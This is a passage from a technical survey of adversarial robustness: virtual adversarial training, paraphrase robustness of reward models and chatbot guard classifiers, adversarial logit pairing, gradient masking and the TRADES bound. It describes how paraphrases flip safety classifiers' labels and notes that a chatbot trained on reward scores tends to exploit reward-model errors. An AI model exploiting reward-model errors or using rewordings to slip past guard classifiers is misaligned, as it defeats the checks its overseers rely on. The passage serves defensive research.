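Here H is the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0. To see which r makes this largest, write r as a sum of H's eigenvectors, r = c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + …, where the eigenvectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. If λᵢ is the eigenvalue that belongs to uᵢ, then

rᵀHr = λ₁c₁² + λ₂c₂² + …

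The squares of the perturbation's coefficients add up to at most ε². Their sum weighted by the eigenvalues is therefore largest when the perturbation has length ε and points along u₁, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, λ₁. The worst perturbation is approximately εu₁, and the penalty is approximately ½ε²λ₁.

Although H is a matrix of second derivatives, it doesn't measure how sharply the network's output bends. Working out the derivatives of the KL divergence gives

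H = Σₖ ∇pₖ ∇pₖᵀ / pₖ

which contains only first derivatives of the class probabilities. To second order, VAT is thus a penalty on the slope of the output, and it works in ReLU networks, where the second derivatives of the scores are zero almost everywhere.

Logistic regression shows where the penalty is largest. If p is the probability of the positive class and w the vector of weights, the approximate penalty in the 2015 paper is

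½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖w‖₂²

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, but only about 0.01 where p = 0.99. With the same weights, the penalty is therefore about 25 times as large for an image on the boundary as for one that the classifier labels with 99% confidence. Training can reduce the penalty by making the output flatter or by moving the boundary to where there are few images.

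### Power iteration

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so H has more than nine million entries, and computing its eigenvectors for every image would be far too slow. Power iteration finds the leading eigenvector using only products of H with a vector. It starts from a random direction d and repeatedly replaces d with Hd, rescaled to length one. Multiplying by H scales the part of d along uᵢ by λᵢ. If λ₁ is ten times λ₂ and d starts with equal parts of u₁ and u₂, their ratio is 10 to 1 after one round and 100 to 1 after two.

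The product Hd doesn't require H either. It is approximately the difference between two gradients of D, one at a small step ξd and one at zero, divided by ξ. CURE uses the same finite-difference trick, but VAT needs only one gradient because the gradient at zero vanishes:

Hd ≈ ∇D(ξd) / ξ

With one round of power iteration, a training step goes as follows:

1. Run the network on the image and keep its output p(x) as a fixed target.
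2. Draw a random direction d of length one.
3. Compute the gradient g of D with respect to the perturbation at ξd, with ξ = 0.000001.
4. Set r = ε g / ‖g‖₂.
5. Compute KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + r) ) and its gradient with respect to the network's parameters, treating both p(x) and r as constants.
6. Add this gradient, multiplied by α, to the gradient of the ordinary loss and update the parameters.

Both r and p(x) also depend on the parameters. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues tried including r's dependence in the gradient, but its derivative was so volatile that the penalty no longer worked well. Holding both r and p(x) constant improved the results further than holding r constant alone.

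Each step takes three backward passes, compared with one in ordinary training and eight in adversarial training with seven PGD steps. More rounds of power iteration did not reduce the test error on CIFAR-10, which was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. Miyato and colleagues infer that the largest eigenvalue of H, λ₁, was much larger than the second largest, λ₂, in their networks. Also, with ten classes, the formula for H allows at most nine of its 3,072 eigenvalues to be nonzero, so a single round removes any part of the starting vector outside those nine directions. Miyato and colleagues caution that one round may not be enough for other data or models.

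### Learning from unlabelled images

VAT learns which class belongs where from the labelled images, and uses the unlabelled ones to find where the boundary should not run. In a 2017 demonstration, Miyato and colleagues used 8 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. At first the boundary cut through groups of neighbouring points, and the penalty was high along the cut. Training moved the boundary out of these groups, so that the classifier gave the points around each labelled point the same class. This helps only if points that lie close together usually belong to the same class.

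For the tests on images, they used 1,000 labels for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers with 73,257 training images, and 4,000 labels for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000. The other training images, apart from any they kept for validation, went in without labels. These are the natural error rates without image augmentation:

| Network and method | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
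| Small network, random perturbations | 8.41% | 18.56% |
| Small network, VAT | 6.83% | 14.87% |
| Large network, VAT | 5.77% | 14.18% |
| Large network, VAT and entropy term | 4.28% | 13.15% |

The entropy term, a second penalty, favours confident predictions and so also pushes the boundary away from the images. Without it, VAT did slightly worse on SVHN than the Π-model, which penalises output change under random alterations. The Π-model's published error rates with the large network were 5.43% on SVHN and 16.55% on CIFAR-10.

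Comparisons with published figures can mislead, because each group tunes its own method. Suzuki and Sato (2020), in *Adversarial Transformations for Semi-Supervised Learning*, reran several methods with the same network, protocol and numbers of labels. On CIFAR-10, training on the labelled images alone gave an error of 20.35%, the Π-model 16.24% and VAT with the entropy term 13.68%. On SVHN, the figures were 12.33%, 7.81% and 5.32%. VAT therefore kept its advantage when a different group tested it, at least in combination with the entropy term.

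Both small and large values of ε limit the method. With a small ε, two images of the same class that are more than 2ε apart may still get different labels. With a large ε, some perturbed images belong to a different class, and the penalty then trains the network to ignore a real difference. Raising ε from 6 to 10 increased the CIFAR-10 error from 13.68% to 14.31%, but starting training with a small ε and raising it gradually to 10 reduced the error to 13.26%. These values of ε apply to rescaled images and are not comparable with the radii in earlier sections.

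### Worst-case and random perturbations

Random perturbation training uses the same penalty, but r points in a random direction. To second order, a random r of length ε changes the output on average by ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue of H, while the worst r changes it by ½ε² times the largest. If one eigenvalue dominates, the worst direction has about 3,072 times the effect of a random one on a CIFAR-10 image. A larger radius can partly compensate for the weaker effect of random perturbations. For handwritten digits, Miyato and colleagues searched radii from 5 to 15 for random perturbations and from 1 to 3 for VAT.

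VAT had a lower error than random perturbations even when the radii were tuned separately. With 100 labelled digits, the error was 1.36% for VAT and 6.81% for random perturbations. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, where the penalty only smooths the output, the gap was smaller. The error was 6.67% without either penalty, 6.30% with random perturbations and 5.81% with VAT.

The choice of direction matters in itself, apart from the noise that random directions add to the training updates. Miyato and colleagues tested this on the digits by averaging the gradients from nine random perturbations for each update, which reduced the noise at the start of training to about VAT's level. Even with its best weight, the random penalty still did worse than VAT.

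In 2016, Zheng and colleagues published stability training, which is closely related to the random version. They add Gaussian noise to the pixels and penalise the difference between the outputs on the clean and noisy images, while the ordinary loss uses only the clean image. They were mainly concerned with everyday distortion from compression, resizing and cropping, for which an average-case penalty is a reasonable choice.

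The kind of perturbation can matter as much as searching for the worst one. Suzuki and Sato replaced VAT's perturbations with a combination of noise and small geometric transformations, such as shifts and rotations. When these were chosen at random, the error was lower than VAT's on CIFAR-10 (12.71% against 13.68%) but higher on SVHN (6.06% against 5.32%). Searching for the worst combination reduced the error to 11.70% on CIFAR-10 and 3.10% on SVHN.

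### Better accuracy is not resistance to attack

Miyato and colleagues wanted to lower natural error, so they chose the radius ε that gave the best accuracy on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 this radius was so large that the perturbed images were barely recognisable. Someone defending against an adversary instead starts with a radius small enough to leave the content of the image intact.

The VAT paper includes one test of robustness. Two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with VAT and one without, were each used to generate a set of perturbed images, and both networks then classified both sets. The VAT network made far fewer mistakes on both sets when the images were corrupted but still recognisable.

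Virtual adversarial perturbations are a weak attack. The search takes a single step, and the random starting direction determines the perturbation's sign, because H gives r and −r the same value. For a two-class linear classifier, half of the perturbations would push the image away from the boundary. Qin and colleagues' results for one-step adversarial training showed that a good result against one-step perturbations is little evidence of robustness. TRADES uses a similar penalty but searches for the perturbation with repeated PGD steps.

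### Smoothness in the space of word embeddings

For text, VAT adjusts embeddings instead of pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model learns in training and uses to represent a word or part of a word, and these numbers can change by any amount. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used VAT for text classification in 2016, as Suzuki and Sato mention. *SMART* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2019) adds a similar penalty to fine-tuning, the stage in which a pretrained language model learns a particular task from a limited number of examples.

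SMART's penalty differs from VAT's in two details. It sums the KL divergences in both directions, and it lets each number in the embedding change by at most 0.00001 (an ℓ∞ bound). The search for the perturbation starts from small random noise and takes one gradient step. SMART also adds a proximal term, which penalises differences between the model's current output and its output under a running average of earlier parameters.

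On RTE, a task with 2,500 training examples in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, SMART raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 63.5% to 71.2%. On MNLI, a similar task with 393,000 examples, accuracy rose from 84.5% to 85.6%. When Jiang and colleagues removed one component at a time, RTE accuracy was still 71.2% with only the smoothness penalty and 70.8% with only the proximal term, so either component alone gives nearly the whole gain. On MNLI the smoothness penalty helped more, with 85.4% on its own against 84.8% for the proximal term.

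The SMART paper gives results on ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, as evidence of robustness. The larger model, RoBERTa, reached a test accuracy of 57.1% with SMART, compared with a published 53.7% without it. But ANLI contains difficult new questions rather than altered copies of questions that the model gets right, so the result is weak evidence about boundary error. SMART also flattens the output only within a radius of 0.00001 around each training sentence's embedding. That radius is almost certainly much smaller than the difference between any two words, so no rewording would fall within it.

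### Reward models that score paraphrases alike

Another approach uses real rewordings as the perturbations instead of changing the embeddings. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, did this for reward models, which score responses to a prompt. Developers use these models to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers. A reward model's decision is its ranking of two responses, so the score difference acts as the margin, and pairs with equal scores form the boundary. Errors near this boundary matter more than usual because a chatbot trained to get high scores will tend to exploit them.

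The benchmark applies 28 kinds of alteration to pairs of responses, including paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks. One alteration swaps the format of the final answers between two responses to a mathematics problem. This alone reduced one model's accuracy in ranking the pairs from more than 95% to 73%.

To reduce such errors, Wu and colleagues had a language model paraphrase every training response y into a new version ỹ. With s as the human score for the response to prompt x, training minimises the average of

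(RM(x, y) − s)² + α (RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10. There is no search for the worst paraphrase, so this resembles stability training more than VAT. The table compares the ranking accuracy of a standard reward model with that of the penalised one:

| Kind of prompt | Standard, original text | Standard, altered text | Penalised, original text | Penalised, altered text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
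| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalised model loses less accuracy than the standard model in every category when the text changes, but its accuracy on the original text is 1.7 to 5.7 points lower. On safety prompts, it is less accurate than the standard model even on altered text. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because their training data contained no explicit safety examples.

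Robustness improved mostly against alterations that were not used in training. On reasoning prompts, the drop in accuracy under paraphrasing grew from 4.9 to 5.5 points, while the average drop under the other alterations shrank from 21.9 to 16.6. The penalty seems to have reduced the model's general reliance on surface features more than it taught the model to recognise paraphrases.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding the paraphrases as ordinary training examples with the original human scores, but this helped less than the penalty. For chat, the drop was 15.3 points with standard training, 12.2 with the added examples and 7.9 with the penalty. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty because it had a weight of 10, while the added examples had a weight of 1.

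In a final test, each reward model chose the best of 64 candidate answers to a prompt, or supplied such choices as training data for a chatbot. The penalised model's answers won up to 59% of comparisons with the standard model's. The language model that judged the comparisons had also written the paraphrases, so its preferences may have influenced both the paraphrases and the judgements. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) extends the question to robots, testing whether a reward model gives a recorded movement the same score when the wording of the goal changes.

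### Safety classifiers

A guard model estimates the probability that a chatbot's response is safe, and usually flags the response as unsafe if that probability is below 0.5. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) gives an example in which two harmless refusals with much the same meaning scored 0.98 and 0.41, so the guard would have flagged the second.

Six open guard models were tested on paraphrases of each response, and a response counted as flipped if at least one paraphrase changed its label. Among responses with an original score of 0.75 or more, fewer than 1% flipped. Among those with a score of 0.25 or less, which indicates a confident unsafe rating, between 36% and 75% flipped, depending on the model. These high rates are surprising because the responses scored far from the threshold. Several of the rates are round figures, such as 50%, 60% and 75%, which suggests that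 this group contained few responses.

Their remedy needs no labels. They compute one target score for each set of paraphrases, then train the model to bring every paraphrase's score closer to it. Using the average, the obvious target, failed because scores drifted upwards until, for some models, no response counted as confidently unsafe. Flip rates were very low because the models called nearly everything safe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. An output-change penalty always allows this shortcut, and here there was no ordinary loss on labelled data to counteract it.

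Pinneri and Louizos therefore chose a target that depends on the spread of the scores. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score much lower, the target is the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, it is the 40th. Flip rates fell for all six models, and benchmark accuracy rose for five. For the larger version of LLaMA Guard, the average flip rate fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%.

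The improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk. LLaMA Guard's flip rate fell from 58% to 37% on confidently unsafe responses but rose from 6.5% to 10.0% on confidently safe ones. For Granite Guardian, another guard model, the rate on confidently safe responses rose from 18.9% to 26.9%. The groups are based on each model's own scores, so they are not identical before and after training. Even so, these figures don't show that the models became stable under rewording in general.

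### What "near the boundary" means for text

Boundary distance has no exact counterpart for text, because sentences don't vary continuously. Distance between embeddings is easy to compute, but most points in embedding space correspond to no text, so the nearest point on the boundary may not correspond to any sentence.

Most of this research instead defines a neighbourhood as a list of paraphrases, and the error rate depends on how researchers count failures. Pinneri and Louizos count a response as unstable if any paraphrase flips it, which is similar to robust error. But this rate rises as the list gets longer. If each paraphrase had an independent 2% chance of flipping the label, 10 paraphrases would flip 18% of responses and 50 would flip 64%. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a milder measure, the probability that a correct answer becomes wrong when the model answers by majority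 vote across the paraphrases. A question that fails under four of ten paraphrases is stable under the majority vote, though Pinneri and Louizos would count it as unstable.

Uncertainty in the model's output is a rough substitute for distance from the decision boundary. *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026) tests this on a model that answers questions about chest X-rays. The original model answered 78.7% of the questions correctly, yet rewording flipped 74% of its predictions. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights cut this to 13%. The entropy of a single answer, which is high when the probabilities are close to even, predicted the flips fairly well. When an answer that flipped was paired with one that didn't, the flipped answer had higher entropy about 82% of the time. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language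 Models* (2026) relies on the same connection, selecting flip-prone test questions by how close their margin is to zero. This substitute can fail, because a high score doesn't guarantee stability for text or images, and the guard models flipped even on responses they had confidently rated unsafe.

A paraphrase can also change the meaning, so a different answer may be correct. A small ε largely rules this out for pixels, but with text someone has to check every rewording. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models, excludes rewordings that invert a question, such as asking whether a finding is absent instead of present. Of the remaining paraphrases, those that reframed presence and absence without changing the meaning still caused the most flips, and simple word substitutions caused the fewest. Wu and colleagues make changes in meaning matter less by comparing rankings. Surrounding both responses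 with quotation marks may make each of them worse, but it should not change which is better.

Automatic checks can accept paraphrases that change the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small language model to write and judge the paraphrases, and report a precision of just over 90% for the judge on a standard test. If one in ten accepted paraphrases had a different meaning, a list of ten would contain at least one of these about 65% of the time, and some of the counted flips would be correct answers. For the fine-tuned X-ray model, only 10 of the 114 flips came from rewordings that changed the meaning.

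In training, a paraphrase that changes the correct answer does the same harm as too large an ε in VAT, because the penalty trains the model to give the same answer to inputs that should get different ones. For a guard model, these inputs could be a harmless response and a dangerous one that differ by a single word.

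## Adversarial logit pairing: a penalty that failed under stronger attacks

Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) penalises changes in the class scores, or logits, rather than in the probabilities that virtual adversarial training (VAT) compares. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed it as an addition to adversarial training and reported a large gain in robustness on ImageNet. Later that year, two other groups ran longer attacks on networks trained this way and found that little of the gain remained.

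### The penalty and its cheaper variants

Adversarial training rewards a network for labelling an adversarial copy correctly, but its loss doesn't depend on which image the copy came from. Kannan and colleagues wanted to add that information. Let z(x) be the vector of scores for an image and z(x̃) the scores for a copy perturbed by PGD. ALP minimises

adversarial training loss + α × average of ‖z(x) − z(x̃)‖²

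The first term usually covers unaltered images and adversarial copies in equal numbers, a mixture called half-adversarial training below.

This penalty is stricter than VAT's in that it can be positive even when the probabilities don't change. For example, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (5, 4, 3) give the same probabilities, so their KL divergence is zero, but their squared distance is 27. On MNIST, ALP gave better robustness than VAT at several settings.

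Clean logit pairing penalises the distance between the scores of two randomly chosen training images, which usually belong to different classes, so it needs no adversarial copies. Kannan and colleagues intended it as a control, to see how much the pairing contributed by itself, and were surprised by how well it worked. On SVHN, it gave a robust accuracy of 39.1%, against 44.4% for half-adversarial training. They suspected that it worked by keeping the scores small, so they also tried logit squeezing, which penalises the size of the score vector directly. Logit squeezing reached 86.4% on MNIST, against 93.2% for half-adversarial training. Both methods add random noise to the training images and take little more computation than ordinary training.

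All three penalties are hard to trust because a network can lower them by shrinking its scores. Halving every score cuts the squared distance to a quarter without moving the decision boundary. The ordinary loss discourages very small scores, but a network can still achieve part of the reduction this way.

### The claim on ImageNet

Kannan and colleagues allowed a perturbation radius of 16/255 and gave the adversary full knowledge of the network (a white-box attack). Each attack was targeted, meaning it aimed to make the network output a particular wrong class, either a random one or the one to which the network gave the lowest probability. Many of the thousand classes are similar breeds of dog, so an attack that only swaps one breed for another is not very informative. The strongest attacks took ten steps.

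With an InceptionV3 network, the best earlier defence labelled 1.5% of the images correctly under these attacks, half-adversarial training 3.9% and ALP 27.9%. With a ResNet-101, ALP reached 30.2%.

The 3.9% for half-adversarial training was a poor baseline. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports 39.2% on ImageNet for a ResNet-152 with adversarial training and no pairing penalty, under a 2,000-step attack. The networks and training set-ups differed, so this is not a controlled comparison, but adversarial training could clearly do far better on ImageNet than Kannan and colleagues' version did.

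### Longer attacks on the released network

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tested a residual network that Kannan and colleagues had released with their code. They lowered its accuracy significantly just by raising the number of attack steps in that code from 20 to 100. They then ran their own PGD attack for up to 1,000 steps at the same radius of 16/255. The network classified 0.6% of the images correctly and assigned 98.6% to the wrong class that the attack had targeted. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy was 0.1%.

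In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but said their published numbers came from different models, which they had not released. The 0.6% therefore doesn't directly refute the 27.9%. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) point out in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* that the released network also differed from the main proposal. Its training applied the ordinary loss only to unaltered images and used adversarial copies only in the penalty.

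Mosbach and colleagues tested both versions of ALP, as well as the cheaper variants, on networks that they trained themselves. They first used PGD with its usual settings and then searched for better ones. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the usual attack took 40 steps of 0.01 from one random start, and the strongest took 200 steps of about 0.2 from each of 10,000 random starts. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, the attack went from 10 steps and one start to 400 larger steps and 100 starts. These are the robust accuracies on 1,000 test images:

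| Training method | MNIST, usual attack | MNIST, strongest attack | CIFAR-10, usual attack | CIFAR-10, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| ALP, ordinary loss on unaltered images only | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| ALP with half-adversarial training | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| Half-adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
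| ALP with fully adversarial training | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |
| Fully adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |

The variants that need less compute lost nearly all of their apparent robustness. ALP kept a small advantage over half-adversarial training, but not when the training was fully adversarial. On CIFAR-10 the advantage was 3.4 points, or 34 images out of 1,000, and natural accuracy was 2.3 points lower. The gain on MNIST was at most 17 images, which could be due to chance.

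Mosbach and colleagues also attacked an ALP network that Kannan's group had released for Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. They then trained their own networks and found that the kind of attack used in training affected robustness more than the penalty did. Half-adversarial training reached 9.4% robust accuracy when its training attacks targeted the least likely class and 17.9% when they could target any wrong class. Engstrom and colleagues had criticised ALP for using targeted attacks in training, because an attack aimed at one class can miss a nearer boundary with another. Adding ALP to the second version raised robust accuracy from 17.9% to 20.1% but lowered natural accuracy from 54.7% to 37.4%.

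### How the loss surface hides a nearby boundary

PGD chooses each step using only the gradient at its current point. If the loss is almost flat around the image, the gradient may give little information about where the boundary lies, and if the surface is bumpy, the steps can end on a small peak where the label is still correct. In either case, the attack can miss a nearby adversarial example. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around test images and found that ALP sometimes lowered the loss near the image and made the surface bumpier. Their attack needed more steps against the ALP network than against an ordinary one, but at the full radius it reduced the accuracy of both to nearly zero.

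The attack's settings therefore matter a great deal. On MNIST, a pixel needs 30 of the usual 40 steps to move by the full radius, leaving few to change direction. With the larger step, it needs only two, and the attack can jump over small bumps in the loss. Taking more and larger steps from a single start reduced the accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%, and using 10,000 starts reduced it to 5.0%. For some images, very few starts led to an adversarial example. If one start in 1,000 succeeds, ten starts find an example about 1% of the time, but 10,000 starts almost always find one.

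A weak attack during training can create such a surface, as Qin and colleagues found with one or two PGD steps. This happens because the network can lower its training loss by making the short search fail instead of moving the boundary away. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) reports experiments that varied the training settings to find the cause of ALP's failure. With the original paper's ten-step search, accuracy under a 2,000-step attack was similar to what Engstrom and colleagues had found. Training with 30 steps instead raised that accuracy by 19.7 points, while other changes, such as a different optimiser, made little difference.

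Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing don't search for adversarial examples during training, so a weak search can't explain why they failed. Mosbach and colleagues show that these penalties distort the loss surface, but they don't show exactly how the distortion arises.

Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) later made a new case for squeezing in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. Using the linear formula for boundary distance, they found that adversarial training shrinks the score gap but shrinks the gradients much more. They hoped that squeezing the scores would shrink the gradients too. Squeezing without noise in training left an MNIST network with 0% robust accuracy. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise and a strong penalty reached 52.30% at ε = 8/255 under 20 steps of PGD, against 45.84% for an adversarially trained network.

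An attack of 1,000 steps then reduced the accuracy from 52.30% to 40.94%. Shafahi and colleagues argue that the surface was not convoluted, partly because extra steps made no substantial difference. But a drop of 11 points is large compared with that of the TRADES network in the first section, whose measured accuracy fell by only 0.18 points when the attack went from 20 to 1,000 steps.

### Checking for gradient masking

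Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) made gradient masking a central concern with *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which appeared a month before ALP. They examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference, found that seven relied on unusable gradients, and broke six of these completely and one partially. Some of the defences used operations with no proper derivative, some added randomness when classifying, and some ran computations so long that the gradient vanished or exploded. ALP does none of these things, which shows that masking can also arise from training alone.

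Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's weights does better than one with access.
- Some images keep their correct label even when the perturbation can be of any size.
- Random sampling within the radius finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not make the attack succeed more often.

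A network can show none of these signs and still mask its gradients. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn of this in defences that add random noise.

Kurakin and Goodfellow, two of the three people who proposed ALP, later co-wrote a fuller set of checks, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019). It recommends doubling the number of steps until the attack stops improving, trying different step sizes and using at least ten random starts. Testing should go well beyond what seems enough, since an adversary who can run 100 steps can usually run 1,000. Ten starts would still have missed many of the adversarial examples that Mosbach and colleagues found with 10,000.

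Carlini and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy over a range of radii. At ε = 0.5, with pixel values from 0 to 1, an adversary can turn every image into the same plain grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If the measured accuracy is higher than that, the attack is not working properly.

Gradient-free attacks offer a different kind of check. The one that Mosbach and colleagues used, SPSA, comes from *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). It estimates the slope of the loss from the network's outputs alone:

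1. Draw a random list v of +1s and −1s, one for each pixel.
2. Compute the loss at x + δv and at x − δv, for a small δ.
3. Divide the difference by 2δ and multiply it by v, which gives a rough estimate of the gradient.
4. Average many such estimates, take a step and project back into the allowed set.

Because δ is not infinitely small, SPSA's gradient estimate can smooth over tiny bumps and flat spots in the loss. If SPSA finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, PGD is not working properly. On the MNIST network with logit squeezing, SPSA reduced accuracy to 54.1%, while the usual PGD attack reduced it only to 70.6%, so the comparison correctly showed that PGD was failing. After Mosbach and colleagues improved PGD's step size and number of steps, PGD with a single start reduced accuracy to 39.0%. SPSA was now the weaker attack, so the comparison no longer revealed a problem, even though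 the true robust accuracy was at most 5.0%.

Researchers still compare SPSA with PGD to check for gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) found SPSA weaker than PGD on all but one type of model and concluded that the others did not mask their gradients. The results for logit squeezing show that SPSA being weaker than PGD does not rule out gradient masking.

Plots of the loss surface are also weak evidence, because they show only two directions out of hundreds or thousands. Shafahi and colleagues' plots looked smooth, yet extra attack steps lowered accuracy by 11 points. Mosbach and colleagues' plots for one ALP network on MNIST show a peak at the image, which would normally suggest masking. That network still kept 88.9% accuracy under their strongest attack.

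Attacks sometimes fail because of the loss they use. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers of marks on ballot papers had the same vanishing gradients that Croce and Hein demonstrated, and a modified loss restored a usable gradient. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes a less obvious case. An attack usually tries to lower the correct class's score and raise another's at the same time. If these goals require opposite changes to a pixel, the attack follows whichever score changes faster, even when the boundary lies the other way. The remedy is to attack each score separately before attacking the difference between them. This lowered the measured robustness of 6 of 17 published defences by more than two points compared with the best previous single attack.

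Similar problems have led to overstated robustness for some TRADES networks, according to the literature review *Auto-ART* (2026). AutoAttack makes such errors less likely but cannot rule them out.

Carlini and colleagues therefore ask researchers to release the exact model that produced their published results, so that others can try new attacks on it. Kannan and colleagues had released code and several trained networks, but not the ones that produced the 27.9%, so nobody outside the group could check that figure directly.

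## TRADES: a trainable bound on the boundary error

Adversarial logit pairing penalises the squared distance between scores, which has no proven connection to robust error. Zhang and colleagues derived TRADES from robust error itself. They split it into natural error and boundary error, found an upper bound on each that gradient descent can reduce, and trained networks to minimise the two bounds together. However, their theorem is for two-class classifiers, and the penalty people use for images differs from the one in the theorem.

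### Surrogate losses and calibration

With two classes, the label y is +1 or −1, and the network computes a single score f(x) whose sign is the predicted label. The product y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct, so it serves as the margin. A surrogate loss φ converts this margin into a penalty. The hinge loss, for example, is φ(m) = max(1 − m, 0), which is zero for margins of 1 or more and increases linearly as the margin falls below 1.

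Labels can be uncertain. Let η be the probability that an input's label is +1. If η = 0.8, perhaps because eight out of ten people would call a blurred image positive, even the best classifier is wrong about such inputs 20% of the time. The average cost of giving the input a score s is

C(s) = η φ(s) + (1 − η) φ(−s)

A surrogate loss is classification-calibrated if, for every η other than 0.5, the lowest expected loss among scores that are zero or have the wrong sign is strictly higher than the lowest expected loss among all scores. Without this property, minimising the surrogate loss could produce wrong predictions even with unlimited data. For the hinge loss with η = 0.8, the lowest expected loss is 0.4, at s = 1, but if the score can't be positive, the lowest is 1.0, at s = 0.

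The ψ-transform relates this gap to errors through t = |2η − 1|, the extra error from giving the less likely answer. When η = 0.8, the less likely answer is wrong 80% of the time and the more likely one 20%, so t = 0.6. If the gap between the two lowest expected losses is a convex function of t, ψ(t) equals that gap. Otherwise, ψ is the largest convex function that never exceeds it. For the hinge loss, ψ(t) = t.

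Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe had shown in 2006 how ψ links a surrogate loss to natural error. On an input where the classifier gives the less likely answer, the extra error is t and the extra cost is at least ψ(t). On all other inputs the extra error is zero, and so is ψ(0). Because ψ is convex, the inequality survives averaging over all inputs:

ψ(natural error − lowest possible natural error) ≤ surrogate excess

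The surrogate excess is the classifier's average surrogate loss minus the lowest average that any function could reach. Natural error is therefore at most ψ⁻¹(surrogate excess) above the lowest possible value. The table gives four calibrated losses, and its last column shows how much extra natural error each allows when the surrogate excess is 0.02:

| Surrogate loss | φ(m) | ψ(t) | Extra natural error allowed |
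|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(1 − m, 0) | t | 2.0% |
| Sigmoid | 1 − tanh(m) | t | 2.0% |
| Exponential | exp(−m) | 1 − √(1 − t²) | 19.9% |
| Logistic | log₂(1 + exp(−m)) | ½(1 − t) log₂(1 − t) + ½(1 + t) log₂(1 + t) | 16.6% |

The logistic loss is the two-class form of cross-entropy, so the guarantee is fairly weak for the loss that most networks use.

### Deriving the upper bound

Theorem 3.1, the main result of the TRADES paper, adds a bound on boundary error. For every classifier f, every distribution of the data and every λ > 0,

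robust error − lowest possible natural error ≤ ψ⁻¹(surrogate excess) + average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of φ( f(x) f(x + δ) / λ )

The proof takes five steps:

1. Robust error is natural error plus boundary error. Subtracting the lowest possible natural error leaves the extra natural error plus the boundary error.
2. The extra natural error is at most ψ⁻¹(surrogate excess), because φ is calibrated.
3. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that lie within ε of the boundary. Dropping the words "that the classifier gets right" can only make this share larger.
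4. An input lies within ε of the boundary if some allowed δ gives f(x + δ) the opposite sign to f(x), which makes the product f(x) f(x + δ) negative. Dividing by λ does not change the sign.
5. Each such input adds 1 to the count. If φ is at least 1 for negative arguments, the value of φ at the worst δ is at least as large as what the input adds to the count.

The published theorem requires only that φ(0) ≥ 1, but the last step also requires φ ≥ 1 for negative arguments. All four losses in the table meet this condition.

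The third and fifth steps make the bound loose. A misclassified input near the boundary counts in both the natural error and the penalty. The penalty can also be far from 0 or 1. With the hinge loss and λ = 1, scores of 0.5 before the perturbation and 0.4 after it give a penalty of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, although the label stays the same. Scores of 3 and −3 give a penalty of 10 for a single changed label. Setting λ to 0.1 reduces the first penalty to zero but raises the second to 91. The theorem holds for every λ, so it doesn't help in choosing one.

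Zhang and colleagues tested the bound on an easy task, telling handwritten 1s from 3s, with ε = 0.1 and the hinge loss. For four values of λ, the right-hand side was larger than the left by between about 0.0059 and 0.0068. The left-hand side was only about 0.006, because robust accuracy was above 99.3%, so the bound was about twice the quantity it bounds, although they describe the gap as very small.

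### What the matching lower bound shows

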